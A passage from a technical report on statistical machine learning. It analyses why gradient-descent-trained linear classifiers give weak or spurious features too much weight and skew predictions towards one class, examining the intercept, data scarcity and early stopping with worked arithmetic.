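The problem also occurs in methods that don't use gradient descent. Leino and colleagues cite Rennie and colleagues (2003), who described how naive Bayes, which treats features as independent, over-predicts classes with correlated features. Gradient descent starts with the same error but gradually corrects it during training.

### When the correction takes almost forever

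For the squared loss, the error shrinks exponentially during training. For the logistic loss on separable data, it can persist for as long as anyone is likely to train, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They studied spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, a classifier may learn to tell cows from camels partly by the grass or sand in the background.

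Their simplest dataset has labels of −1 and +1 and two features. The reliable feature always equals the label. The spurious feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.9, and otherwise has the opposite sign. A classifier therefore needs no weight on the spurious feature, and the maximum-margin classifier gives it none. Gradient descent still starts by giving it 2p − 1 = 0.8 times the weight of the reliable feature, because the first step is proportional to the average of label times input. Scaling the features to equal variance makes no difference, since their variances are already equal.

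Nagarajan and colleagues solve the later course exactly for the exponential loss, e^(−label × score), which resembles the logistic loss once predictions are confident. Call the reliable weight r and the spurious weight s. On the 90% of examples where both features agree with the label, the score points the right way by r + s. On the rest, it does so by r − s. Each quantity grows more slowly as its own examples lose their influence on the loss:

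r + s = ln(1 + 2pt) and r − s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

The spurious weight is half the difference between these expressions. It rises towards ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.10 for p = 0.9, and never falls. Relative reliance on the spurious feature fades only because the reliable weight keeps growing, logarithmically with training time. The table compares this with the squared loss on the same data. I calculated its values from the formulas.

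| Training time t | Spurious / reliable weight, exponential loss | Spurious / reliable weight, squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |

Under the exponential loss, examples classified correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and soon every example is classified this way. The squared loss keeps penalising any deviation from its target value, so it removes the spurious weight quickly.

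Nagarajan and colleagues call this failure a statistical skew. They prove that the 1/ln t rate also holds with more than one reliable feature, as long as these features have the same distribution whether or not the spurious feature agrees with the label. The ratio fades more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger, and it is zero at p = 0.5.

A classifier can predict correctly even while the spurious feature's share of the weight fades slowly. In the two-feature example, it gets every case right from the first step because the reliable feature always has the larger weight. It would make an error only if the spurious feature took a value outside its training range. At t = 1,000, for instance, that value would have to be about six times larger than in training and point the wrong way (own arithmetic). The result therefore shows that the weights can stay in the wrong proportions for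 a long time, but how many errors this causes depends on the cases the classifier is later given.

To test for the same effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They repeated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no new images and leaves the maximum-margin classifier unchanged. Networks trained on the lopsided set still relied more on the spurious feature, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs with a coloured line added. But repetition changes how much each image counts in the loss, so another training method that stops early might produce the same result.

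### Minority examples

Bachoc and colleagues measured a related delay for groups of examples. They trained a ResNet-18 image network to tell trucks from cars after removing most of the cars, leaving them as about 3% of the data. They trained it first on the trucks alone and then, from that solution, on all the images until the weights had nearly converged. This second stage took an average of 469 epochs (passes over the data) across 30 runs, even though the distance between the two solutions was only 0.6% of the overall size of the weights.

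The figure is for a deliberately unfavourable start. In a separate comparison, training from such a start took 600 epochs to classify more than 99% of the cars in the training data correctly, while training from random weights took 140. With random weights, overall accuracy passed 99% after 100 epochs, when up to a third of the cars could still have been misclassified (own calculation). Someone who watched only overall accuracy would then stop about 40 epochs too early, rather than hundreds.

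Bachoc and colleagues derive a lower bound of (1/Λ) × log(1/ε) on the training time needed to reduce the distance to the final solution to a fraction ε of its starting value, where Λ is the largest curvature of the loss. For the squared loss, curvature is variance, so, as in the exponential law above, no distance can shrink faster than e^(−Λt). The bound contains no term for the size of the minority, but their experiments found that smaller minorities take longer to learn. When they cut one of ten image classes to 30%, 10% and 1% of its original size, a ResNet-18 needed 113%, 164% and 292% more training to reach 90% accuracy on that class than to reach 90% overall.

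These are accuracies on the training data, and more training does not always help with new cases. In a test with boosted decision trees on census data, further training raised accuracy on the minority group, women with high incomes, from 67% to 85% in the training data, while accuracy on unseen cases stayed at 60%.

Unlike a weak feature, a feature that identifies a minority of examples may be very informative, and the delay then leaves it with too little weight. If a reading is zero for everyone outside a 3% minority, its covariance with the label and its variance are both about 3% of what they would be if it varied equally in everyone. By the formula for w(t), its final weight c/v is the same, but it takes about 33 times as long to get there (own arithmetic).

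## Why does scarce data make the error last?

Longer training removes the early error only if it approaches good weights. It approaches the weights that best fit the training sample, and with few examples per feature, these can be far from the best weights for the wider population. Chance differences between patients enlarge small weights. Logistic regression also overstates all its weights when there are many features relative to examples. With even fewer examples, the data become separable, and gradient descent drifts towards a classifier that hardly accounts for variance. These effects can occur together, but they harm the classifier in different ways, and not all of them give weak features too much weight relative to strong ones.

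### Chance errors enlarge small weights

Suppose a researcher wants to tell sick patients from healthy ones using two blood readings, each with variance 1. The class means are 1 apart for the strong reading and 0.1 apart for the weak one, so the optimal weights are 1 and 0.1. The researcher knows the variances and only has to estimate the mean differences, from 22 sick and 22 healthy patients. Each estimated class mean has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 1/√22 = 0.21, and the difference between the two has a standard error of 0.3.

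Both estimates are right on average, but their average size, ignoring the sign, is another matter. For a true weight w and a standard error s, it is

s √(2/π) e^(−w²/2s²) + w (1 − 2Φ(−w/s))

which gives 0.25 for the weak reading and 1.00 for the strong one (own arithmetic). On average, the weak reading counts for two and a half times what it should, while the strong reading keeps its proper weight. In 37% of samples, the weak weight even has the wrong sign.

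One such reading does little harm, but the harm from many adds up. With 20 independent weak readings and the strong one, the best possible accuracy is 71%. Weights estimated from the same 44 patients give about 63%, worse than the 69% from the strong reading alone (own arithmetic). Estimating a weight with a standard error of one third of its true value takes 36 patients for the strong reading and 3,600 for a weak one.

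These errors go in both directions. The absolute values of the 20 weak weights add up to about 5 instead of 2, but their signed sum still averages 2. Chance errors alone therefore can't explain why Leino and colleagues found that weak weights exceeded their optimal values on average, or why a classifier would favour the same class across training sets.

They also matter less for features that are weak because of a high variance. A weight is a mean difference divided by a variance, so its standard error is 2 / (σ√n) for n patients, which shrinks as the standard deviation σ grows. In the synthetic data of Leino and colleagues, with weak features of variance 10 and 100 examples, the standard error is 0.063 and the average size of a weak weight is 0.103, barely above the correct 0.1. A classifier with weights computed this way, using 256 weak features and two strong ones, would be right 98.7%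 of the time, against an optimum of 99.6% (own arithmetic). So 100 examples contain nearly enough information to classify such data well, at least for someone who knows the variances and that the features are independent, both of which logistic regression has to learn from the examples.

### Logistic regression overstates every weight

The weights with the lowest logistic loss can be systematically too large, in both the positive and the negative direction, even with five or ten examples per feature. Sur and Candès (2018) showed this in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*. In one simulation, they used 4,000 examples with 800 independent Gaussian features, a ratio of features to examples of κ = 0.2, and generated the labels from a logistic model with known weights. The fitted weights were too large, although many users consider five or ten examples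 per feature enough for the textbook result that the weights are right on average in large samples.

Their theory describes the limit in which examples and features both become numerous while κ stays fixed. The fitted weights then behave like

fitted weight = α × true weight + σ × Z

where Z is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The inflation factor α and the noise term σ depend only on κ and on the signal strength, which is the variance of the true score across cases. For κ = 0.2 and a signal strength of 5, α is 1.499 and σ is 4.744. The classical formula puts the noise at only 2.66.

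The table applies these values to a few true weights, which are large because Sur and Candès gave each feature a variance of only 1/4,000. The last column is this report's own calculation, using the formula for average size given above.

| True weight | Average fitted weight | Average size of the fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

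The inflation factor increases every weight by half, which preserves their proportions, but the noise term distorts those proportions. A feature that should have a tenth of the strong feature's weight ends up with about a quarter, and a useless feature gets almost as much. The usual significance tests don't reliably identify the useless features. In Sur and Candès's tests at the 5% significance level, 10.8% of features with no effect appeared significant.

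Logistic regression overstates the weights because, with 800 of them, it can partly fit chance patterns in the labels. This makes the classes look easier to tell apart in the training data than they really are. The more cleanly the classes separate, the larger the weights it learns, because larger weights make its predictions more confident.

The resulting probabilities are overconfident. If a new case has a true score of 1, its true probability of class 1 is 73%. Inflation alone raises the score to 1.5 and the probability to 82%. The noise in the 800 weights then adds a chance error with a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the classifier may well give a probability anywhere between 35% and 97% (own arithmetic). Sur and Candès found many predictions close to 0 or 1 for cases whose true probabilities were far from both.

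Uniform inflation changes no predicted labels, so any loss of accuracy must come from the noise. For the simulation above, the formula implies that accuracy falls from about 80% with the true weights to about 73% with the fitted ones (own calculation). *SLOE* (Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar simulation, also with 4,000 examples and 800 features, in which accuracy was 70% where 77% was possible. A classifier can therefore give badly overconfident probabilities and still sort cases fairly well.

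With ten examples per feature instead of five, the inflation factor falls to 1.168 and the noise term to 3.35. Simulations with 2,000 examples and 200 features gave a factor of 1.170, so the theory is accurate well before the limit. It also held for features that took only the values 0, 1 and 2 before standardisation, as genetic variants do.

Statisticians had known for decades that small samples inflate the weights. In *Bias Reduction of Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (1993), Firth changed the equations that define the fit to remove the part of the error proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Sur and Candès point out that such classical corrections assume few features relative to examples, in which case the inflation disappears as the sample grows. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, the inflation persists however large the sample.

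Kuchelmeister and van de Geer (2023), in *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples*, separate the size of the weights from their direction. They study n examples with p features each, where p is well below n, and a noise level that determines how often a label contradicts the true score. If the noise is large compared with p log(n) / n, the size and direction can both be estimated from the data. If the noise is smaller, the fitted weights can be far too large, but the error in their direction still shrinks at the rate p log(n) / n, as if the labels had no noise. This is another reason to be cautious about the absolute excess that Leino and colleagues plotted.

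### When no finite best fit exists

As the ratio of features to examples rises, the inflation factor grows without limit until the data become separable, at which point no finite weights minimize the loss.

The threshold is easiest to state for labels unrelated to the features. Cover (1965) counted the labellings of a set of points that a linear classifier can reproduce, and his count implies a threshold of one feature per two examples. With 100 examples, random labels and no intercept, the chance of separability rises from about 2% with 40 features to about 98% with 60 (own arithmetic from Cover's formula).

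Informative features make separation easier, so the threshold falls. Candès and Sur derived its value for logistic models with Gaussian features, and Sur and Candès restate it. The critical ratio is the smallest value, over all numbers t, of the average of

max(0, Z − tV)²

Here Z is a Gaussian variable with variance 1, and V is how far the true score points towards the case's actual label, in standard deviations. With no signal, the best t is 0 and the average is ½, which agrees with Cover's result.

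For the Gaussian model, V is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean D/2. The synthetic data with 256 weak features have D = 5.25, which gives a critical ratio of about 0.01 (own calculation). With 258 features, such data should remain separable up to roughly 25,000 examples. Leino and colleagues used at most 1,000 examples, which is far inside the region where no finite best fit exists.

Their seven real datasets also have at least one feature for every two examples, ranging from 0.59 features per example in pc/mac to 262 in glioma. Most of them are almost certainly separable, although repeated or mostly empty features could prevent this in a dataset such as pc/mac. The formulas for α and σ apply only below the threshold, so they don't describe any of these cases. The direction in which the weights grow is what matters there.

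### The direction of the growing weights

Soudry and colleagues derive that direction from the gradient. Each example pulls on the weights with a force that, for confident predictions, is close to e^(−m), where m is the example's margin, its score measured in the direction of the correct label. An example with m = 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with m = 10 (own arithmetic). As all margins grow, only the examples nearest the boundary still matter. The weights after t steps are approximately

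w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. Soudry and colleagues also show that ŵ is a sum of the nearest examples, which they call support vectors. Each has a positive coefficient if its label is class 1 and a negative one if its label is class 0.

When there are many more features than examples, nearly every example can become a support vector. With thousands of independent readings per patient, two patients' readings rarely line up, so any two examples are almost at right angles once the averages are subtracted. Adding one patient's readings to the weights therefore changes that patient's margin a lot and the other patients' margins very little. The smallest weights that give all patients the same margin must then include about equal contributions from each patient. *Benign Overfitting in Linear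 Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) proves that when examples are nearly orthogonal and similar in length, the maximum-margin classifier is a nearly uniform average of the labelled examples.

When the classes are equally common, such an average weights each feature in proportion to the difference between its class means, without dividing by the variance, just as the first step of gradient descent does. So when features vastly outnumber examples, the final weights point in almost the same direction as they did after the first step, without the correction that later steps would make in a large sample.

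The synthetic data of 2018 are a less extreme case, with 258 features and 100 examples. Their maximum-margin direction can be estimated from a standard approximation, which applies when every example is a support vector. It makes each weight proportional to

mean difference / (variance + h)

The constant h depends on how scarce the examples are. It is the value at which variance / (variance + h), summed over the features, equals the number of examples. Without the two strong features, which barely affect the sum, the equation is 256 × 10 / (10 + h) = 100, so h = 15.6. A weak feature then gets (1 + 15.6) / (10 + 15.6) = 0.65 times the weight of a strong one, whereas the optimal ratio is 0.1. If only some of the examples are support vectors, h is larger and the ratio is closer to 1 (own calculation).

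When data is scarce, the formula adds a positive constant h to every variance, which shrinks the relative difference between a variance of 1 and a variance of 10. When examples are plentiful relative to features, h is zero and the formula divides by the variance alone.

Relative overweighting can thus persist in the classifier that gradient descent approaches, not just appear temporarily during training. In this example, it reduces accuracy only slightly. A plain sum of 100 labelled examples, with a well-placed threshold, would be right 98.4% of the time, compared with the optimum of 99.6% (own arithmetic). That is four times as many errors, but still far too few to produce a skew of 20 points.

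The threshold itself may be less well placed. Gradient descent treats a trained intercept as the weight of an extra feature whose value is always 1. Soudry and colleagues note that the classifier it approaches in the limit therefore minimises the sum of the squared weights plus the squared intercept. A standard maximum-margin classifier minimises only the sum of the squared weights, so the two can put the threshold in different places.

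### Does longer training help?

Practitioners often find that a classifier keeps improving on new cases after it has stopped making errors on the training data. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this happens because the direction of the weights changes much more slowly than the loss, so the margin can still be growing when the training loss is already tiny.

However, most of the turning may happen early. Bao (2026) simulated gradient descent with the exponential loss on two small datasets in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*. In both, the weights quickly came close to their final direction, while their length kept growing slowly. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. For examples of length at most 1 and a margin of 0.1, it covers fast alignment only to within about 72 degrees of the maximum-margin direction (own arithmetic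 from Bao's approximate limit). Still, the simulations suggest that much of a long training run makes the classifier more confident but changes the proportions of its weights little.

Growing weights are harmful if the classes overlap in the population. Separable training data are then misleading, because even the best classifier would make mistakes on new cases. Suppose a classifier puts a new case on the wrong side with a score 2 away from zero. Its logistic loss on that case is 2.1, and doubling the weights raises it to 4.0. The loss on such cases keeps rising as long as the weights grow.

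*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares stopping early with training to the limit. It assumes Gaussian features, labels from a logistic model, and at least as many features as examples. If training stops at the right moment, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows, for every such problem. If training never stops, the average loss on new cases goes to infinity, and the error in the probabilities never falls below a positive constant.

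Overconfidence alone would not change the predicted labels, so Wu and colleagues also examined the error rate. They considered a class of problems in which only a few directions carry information and the number of features is roughly n ln n, where n is the number of training examples. For these problems, they proved that any linear classifier with no training errors has an excess error (its error rate above that of the best possible classifier) of at least order 1/√(ln n). Halving this bound from its value at 1,000 examples would take 10¹² examples (own arithmetic). With early-stopped gradient descent, the number of examples needed grows only as a power of the desired precision.

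One illustration of this result uses 1,000 examples and 2,000 features. The loss and the error rate on new cases were both low at a suitable stopping point, and both rose as the classifier came to fit every training label.

The most direct successor, *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026), uses the Gaussian model of the earlier sections. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini assume two equally common classes with the same covariance and allow for some wrong labels. In their simulation, with 972 examples, 3,888 features and 10% wrong labels, the excess error first fell during training and then rose.

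Buna and colleagues prove that if the variances of successive directions fall quickly enough, no method can beat early-stopped gradient descent by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If the variances fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the excess error of early-stopped gradient descent shrinks as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of training examples. They also prove that when there are about n log n features, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels, including the maximum-margin one, has an excess error of at least the order of 1/log n. Going from 1,000 examples to 8,000 cuts n^(−2/3) by 75% but 1/log n by only 23% (own arithmetic).

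Neither theory gives a usable stopping rule, because both rules require knowing something about the weights that training is meant to find. Buna and colleagues stop when the weight vector is four times as long as the optimal one. Wu and colleagues stop when the training loss has fallen to the level that the true weights, or the most important part of them, would give. Wu and colleagues also show that stopping early resembles a penalty on squared weights. For a suitable penalty strength, the weight vectors from the two methods always lie within 45 degrees of each other. *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2019) extended the theory of Sur and Candès to such penalties, including cases where the unpenalised fit does not exist.

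These results are compatible with the earlier finding that stopping early leaves noisy features with too much weight, because the information lies in different directions in the two cases. In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, the 100 informative directions were also the 100 with the highest variance, so training learned the signal before the chance patterns in the sample. The guarantee of Buna and colleagues likewise limits the length of the optimal weight vector. A direction with variance v and optimal weight w contributes w²v to D², so the limit also restricts how much a low-variance direction can contribute.

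The two blood readings from the first section have the opposite pattern, because the noisier one is also the less informative. Gradient descent learns the most important signal last here, so stopping early would lose it. The guarantee doesn't cover the synthetic data of Leino and colleagues either, because its 256 weak features all have the same variance instead of variances that fall away. With few examples, someone training on such data has no good moment to stop, because the weights ignore the variances early in training and later approach a maximum-margin classifier that still mostly ignores them.

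## Why does the overweighting make a classifier favour one class?

In the synthetic data of Leino and colleagues, weights in the wrong proportions reduce accuracy only slightly, yet the trained classifiers strongly over-predicted class 1, so almost all their errors fell on members of class 0. Leino and colleagues attribute this to noise. If most weak features point towards class 1 and training gives them too much weight, their random variation among members of class 0 will push many of those cases over the threshold into class 1.

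That account is incomplete, because the same features vary just as much among members of class 1. In the Gaussian model, the two classes' scores have the same standard deviation whatever the weights are, so larger weights on noisy features spread both classes' scores equally. If the classes are equally common, the error rates on the two classes are equal when the threshold is midway between the mean scores, and differ otherwise (own derivation). We therefore need to explain the position of the threshold as well as the size of the weights.

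### A test on the synthetic row

The 2018 study also tested logistic regression on synthetic data with two equally common classes. Each class had one strong feature of variance 1, and 1,000 weak features of variance 3 all pointed towards class 1. The classifier over-predicted class 1 by 24.1 percentage points, with an accuracy of 74.9%. These figures imply that 24.6% of all cases were class 0 cases misclassified as class 1, and only 0.5% were errors in the other direction (own arithmetic). The classifier therefore misclassified about half of class 0 but almost none of class 1.

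A single step of gradient descent from zero can produce this pattern. As derived earlier, the first step makes the weights proportional to the mean differences, so all 1,002 weights have the same size and only the one for the class 0 strong feature is negative. The intercept doesn't move, because the errors of +½ and −½ cancel. If the weights have size 1, the average score is 1,001 in class 1 and −1 in class 0, with a standard deviation of 54.8 in both. The class 1 average is 18 standard deviations above the threshold of zero. The class 0 average is almost exactly at the threshold, so 49.3% of that class is misclassified. The skew is 24.6 points and the accuracy is 75.4%, within half a point of the published figures.

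The next table separates the two possible faults by combining each set of weights with each threshold (own arithmetic).

| Weights | Intercept of zero | Threshold midway between the classes |
|---|---|---|
| All the same size, as after one step | skew 24.6, accuracy 75.4% | skew 0, accuracy above 99.9% |
| Bayes-optimal | skew 23.9, accuracy 76.1% | skew 0, accuracy above 99.9% |

In this example, the misplaced threshold causes nearly all the skew. Correcting the threshold alone removes all of the skew, although the weak features still have three times their proper weight relative to the strong ones. Correcting the weights alone removes less than one point of skew.

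The reverse experiment gives the same result. With equally common classes, strong weights of 1 and −1, and weak weights of 1/3, the formula in the 2018 study gives an optimal intercept of −166.7 for this example. If the intercept has that value and training triples the weak weights, the skew is less than a tenth of a point. At that intercept, the weak weights would have to be about 200 times too large to produce a skew of 24 points (own arithmetic).

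Part of the original explanation could still hold. The predicted labels depend only on the relative sizes of the parameters, so weights that are too large for their intercept have the same effect as an intercept that is too small for its weights. If the intercept did not grow in proportion to the weights, the absolute excess that Leino and colleagues plotted would accompany a skew towards one class. But the size of the weak weights relative to the strong ones would then matter very little.

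Any classifier with an intercept near zero and most of its weight on the weak features would give figures similar to the published row, so the close match does not show that training stopped after one step. The diagnosis remains an inference because the intercepts are unpublished.

### Why few examples leave the intercept behind

Weak features average zero in class 0, so changing their weights can make the scores of new class 0 cases more or less scattered but cannot lower the average score. Only the intercept and the weight of the class 0 strong feature can lower the average.

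With equal weights, the correct intercept is −500 times the weight of a single weak feature, but one example moves the intercept only about as far as it moves a weak weight. Even if every member of class 0 were misclassified with full confidence, full-batch gradient descent would need at least 250 further steps to bring the intercept to the correct value for the weights set by the first step (own arithmetic).

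In a small sample, the training examples stop requiring this correction long before then. The first step subtracts a multiple of each class 0 example's features from the weights. When the classifier scores that same example, it multiplies each feature value by a weight that includes a negative multiple of that value. This lowers the example's score by about 3,000, in units of half the step size. The combined contribution of the other examples varies at random, with a standard deviation that grows with their number. The table shows the results for class 0 after one step (own arithmetic).

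| Training examples | Standard deviation from the other examples | Class 0 training examples classified correctly | New class 0 cases classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 690 | above 99.9% | 51% |
| 100 | 2,900 | 85% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 27,500 | 55% | 51% |

With 20 examples, the classifier already fits its training set, so its training errors don't reveal that it will misclassify half of all new class 0 cases. With 1,000 examples, the weights alone can no longer separate the training examples so easily. About 225 members of class 0 are on the wrong side of the threshold, and each of them keeps pushing the intercept down, which moves the threshold.

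Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) also study this kind of gap between training scores and new scores in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*. They trained a maximum-margin classifier on 10,000 synthetic examples with 4,000 features each. The smaller class made up 15% of the examples. On new cases, the scores of each class followed a bell curve, and the two curves overlapped. The training scores followed the same curves, except that every score short of the margin had moved up to it. This affected more than half of the examples in the smaller class. They found the same pattern in gene measurements from single cells, and in photographs and film reviews whose features were extracted by a pretrained network.

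Their formulas also separate the effect of the weights from that of the intercept. The class means in their model lie at equal distances on opposite sides of zero, and every feature has variance 1. If the weight vector has length 1, the error rates on new cases approach

smaller class: Φ(−a − b) and larger class: Φ(−a + b)

where b is the intercept and a is the distance of each class mean from zero, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the trained weights and the best ones. Badly proportioned weights reduce a, which raises both error rates by the same amount if b is zero. The intercept trades one error rate against the other. With a = 1 and b = 0, for example, both classes have an error rate of 16%, while b = −1 gives 50% for the smaller class and 2% for the larger (own arithmetic).

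### The intercept after long training

Continued training does not necessarily correct the threshold. In the limit that gradient descent approaches on separable data, the minimised sum includes the squared intercept as well as the squared weights. When examples are few, correcting scores through the intercept therefore adds more to this sum than correcting them through the weights. If the intercept starts at zero, using it to lower the scores of all class 0 examples by 1 adds 1 to the sum. Using the weights to lower a single training example's score by 1 adds about 1/3,000, the inverse of the sum of its squared feature values. For 50 nearly orthogonal examples, the total is about 0.017 (own arithmetic).

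*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) gives a closed-form approximation to the solution. It assumes that every training example is a support vector, that all features have the same variance, and that the class means are at right angles to each other. The class means in the synthetic row are at right angles, and 1,000 of its 1,002 features share a variance. For 100 training examples, with their scores fixed at 1 and −1, the formula gives an intercept of −0.015, whereas a threshold midway between the classes requires −0.47. The resulting skew is 22 points and the accuracy is 78%. With the threshold moved to the midpoint, the same weights would give more than 98% accuracy (own arithmetic). If the intercept were not penalised, as in some other training methods, the formula would put the threshold at the midpoint.

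How far the intercept moves depends on the scale of the features. Mor and Carmon multiply the squared intercept by a penalty factor ρ, which is 1 for gradient descent with the same step size for weights and intercept. They scale their data so that a typical example has length 1, and find that the intercept goes from mobile to practically fixed when ρ is around the square root of the number of features. For the synthetic row, that would be about 32. Rescaling its examples to length 1 raises ρ from 1 to about 3,000 (own arithmetic), far above 32, so the intercept is practically fixed.

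The same approximation can be checked against the 2018 series with 256 weak features, in which the skew was small at low variances, then rose and declined. An intercept that stayed at exactly zero would not explain the small skew at low variances. The table gives the approximate result of long training on 100 examples (own calculation from Mor and Carmon's formula).

| Variance of the weak features | Class 0 cases put in class 1 | Class 1 cases put in class 0 | Skew (points) |
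|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0.3% | 11 |
| 3 | 40% | 1% | 19 |
| 10 | 47% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 50% | 18% | 16 |

As the variance grows, the approximation's skew rises and then falls, as in the experiments. Noisier features make each training example longer, so smaller weights can separate it and the intercept moves less. At very high variances, the classifier starts to miss members of class 1 too, and the errors partly cancel. But at a variance of 1, the approximation gives a skew of 11 points, where the experiments showed "little skew". This may be because the actual classifiers had not trained for long enough to reach this limit, or because not every example is a support vector.

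When the classes differ in size, the intercept can also move too far. With 100 training examples of one class, 50 of the other, a very large number of features and ρ = 1, Mor and Carmon's formula gives an intercept of 0.33 in favour of the larger class, a third of the margin (own arithmetic). New cases have scores close to zero because the differences that separate the training examples are mostly due to chance, so the intercept determines how nearly all new cases are classified. Mor and Carmon conclude that a trained intercept makes the error rate of the worst class 100% in the limit of infinitely many features, and simulations with 100,000 features were consistent with this. Fixing the intercept at zero lowers the worst class's error rate. This could matter for datasets such as colon and glioma in the 2018 study, where about two thirds of the examples belong to one class.

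The opposite situation arises when the number of examples in one class grows without limit and the other class has only a few. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) describes Owen's result that, in logistic regression, the intercept goes to minus infinity as the larger class grows, while the other weights converge to finite values. The intercept can therefore move arbitrarily far if there are enough training examples to push it.

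### Distance from zero decides which class gains

If the threshold stays near zero, the number of features that point towards each class does not determine the direction of the skew. Two changes to the synthetic data show this (own argument).

If we reverse the sign of 500 of the 1,000 weak features, so that a value of 2 becomes −2, then 501 features point towards each class and the feature asymmetry disappears. Gradient descent gives each reversed feature the same weight with the opposite sign, so the product of weight and value is unchanged. Every score is therefore the same at every step of training, and the classifier still puts about half of class 0 in class 1.

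The other change is to subtract 1 from every weak feature, so that its mean is 0 in class 1 and −1 in class 0. This keeps the asymmetry, because all the weak features still point towards class 1, but it reverses the skew. After the first step, the average score is 1 in class 1 and −1,001 in class 0. The classifier labels all of class 0 correctly but only half of class 1, a skew of −24.6 points.

What changes between these cases is where the class means lie relative to zero. After one step with equally common classes, the midpoint between the two average scores is proportional to

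½ × sum over the features of (μ₁ⱼ² − μ₀ⱼ²)

where μ₁ⱼ and μ₀ⱼ are the means of feature j in the two classes. An intercept of zero is therefore correct only if both class means are equally far from the origin, the point where all features are zero. Otherwise the classifier favours the class whose mean lies further away. In the original synthetic row, the squared distances are 1,001 for class 1 and 1 for class 0.

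Centring the features, by subtracting the midpoint between the class means, puts the two means at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. This changes the intercept the classifier needs, but not the information the features give about the class. *Zero-Complement Extrapolation* (2026) notes that in logistic models, adding a constant to each feature lowers the true intercept by the sum of each constant times its feature's weight. In the synthetic row, centring changes the optimal intercept from −166.7 to zero, which is where gradient descent starts.

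Under the Gaussian model with equally common classes, the expected skew is zero by symmetry, however long training lasts. Reversing the sign of every centred feature and swapping all the labels turns any training set into a mirrored set that is equally likely. Gradient descent starting from zero learns the same weights from both sets but opposite intercepts, so their skews cancel in the average over training sets.

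Centring does not change the other parts of the 2018 explanation. After the first step, the weak features still have three times their proper relative weight, and 99.9% of all features still point towards class 1. Overweighting and feature asymmetry together are therefore not enough to cause a systematic skew.

### When asymmetry is a useful guide

In real data, the class with higher values on most features is often also the class whose mean is further from zero. This is because many features cannot be negative, such as word counts, pixel intensities and rectified activations (the outputs of network units that replace negative values with zero). If such a feature has a higher mean in one class, that mean is also further from zero. For example, if the documents in one class are longer, most of their word counts will be higher, and an intercept stuck near zero will favour that class.

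Even then, counting the features that point towards each class can mislead. In the midpoint formula, each feature contributes half the difference between its class means times their sum, so features with high averages dominate. Suppose one common word appears 20 times per document in class 1 and 19 times in class 0, while ten rare words each appear 0.1 times in class 1 and 0.5 times in class 0. The common word contributes 19.5 in favour of class 1, and the ten rare words together contribute 1.2 in favour of class 0 (own arithmetic). The uncorrected threshold therefore favours class 1, even though ten of the eleven features point towards class 0. This may be one reason why the published asymmetry percentages predicted the skew in the seven real datasets so poorly.

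Distance from zero could also explain skews too large for the mechanism in the synthetic row to produce. When class 0 is centred on the threshold, at most half of its members are misclassified, which limits the skew to 25 points for equally common classes. The near-constant predictions on prostate and smokers require both classes to lie almost entirely on the same side of the threshold.

That can happen when features are far from zero in both classes. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features of variance 1, each with a mean of 10 in class 0 and 10.1 in class 1. The best classifier is right 94% of the time. After one step of gradient descent, all weights are equal, which is the correct proportion. But with the weights set to 0.1, the average score is 1,000 in class 0 and 1,010 in class 1, with a standard deviation of about 3. The classifier assigns every case to class 1, a skew of 50 points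 without any relative overweighting (own arithmetic). Leino and colleagues do not report the feature means of the real datasets or whether they centred them, so it is only a conjecture that this happened in the prostate and smokers datasets.

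## Is gradient descent to blame, or would any training method do it?

Most of the evidence that gradient descent is to blame comes from a comparison in the appendix of the 2018 study. Leino and colleagues trained linear classifiers by several methods on the same kind of synthetic data and averaged the results over 100 runs. Stochastic gradient descent over-predicted class 1 by almost the same amount whichever loss it minimised, while two other solvers produced less skew.

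The losses were the logistic loss, the hinge loss and three relatives (modified Huber, squared hinge and perceptron). Support vector machines, which are linear classifiers built to have a wide margin, use the hinge loss. It is zero for an example whose score is at least 1 on the correct side and increases linearly below that. The agreement between the losses is unsurprising because, when all weights are zero, each loss gives every example equal weight in the gradient. The first full-batch step therefore has the same direction under all of them and differs only in length (own derivation).

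L-BFGS, the first alternative, computes the gradient over the whole training set and uses recent changes in the gradient to estimate the curvature of the loss, so it can take longer steps in the low-variance directions that plain gradient descent learns slowly. Logistic regression fitted this way still showed a skew, but it was weaker and appeared in fewer configurations of the data. There was little skew in support vector machines fitted with sequential minimal optimisation (SMO), which adjusts the influence of two training examples at a time until no adjustment improves the fit.

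The most useful comparison is between the two support vector machines, because both used the hinge loss. The one trained by stochastic gradient descent was as skewed as logistic regression, so the choice of loss cannot explain the difference. The remaining possible explanations are convergence, the penalty on large weights and the treatment of the intercept.

### Convergence, penalty or intercept?

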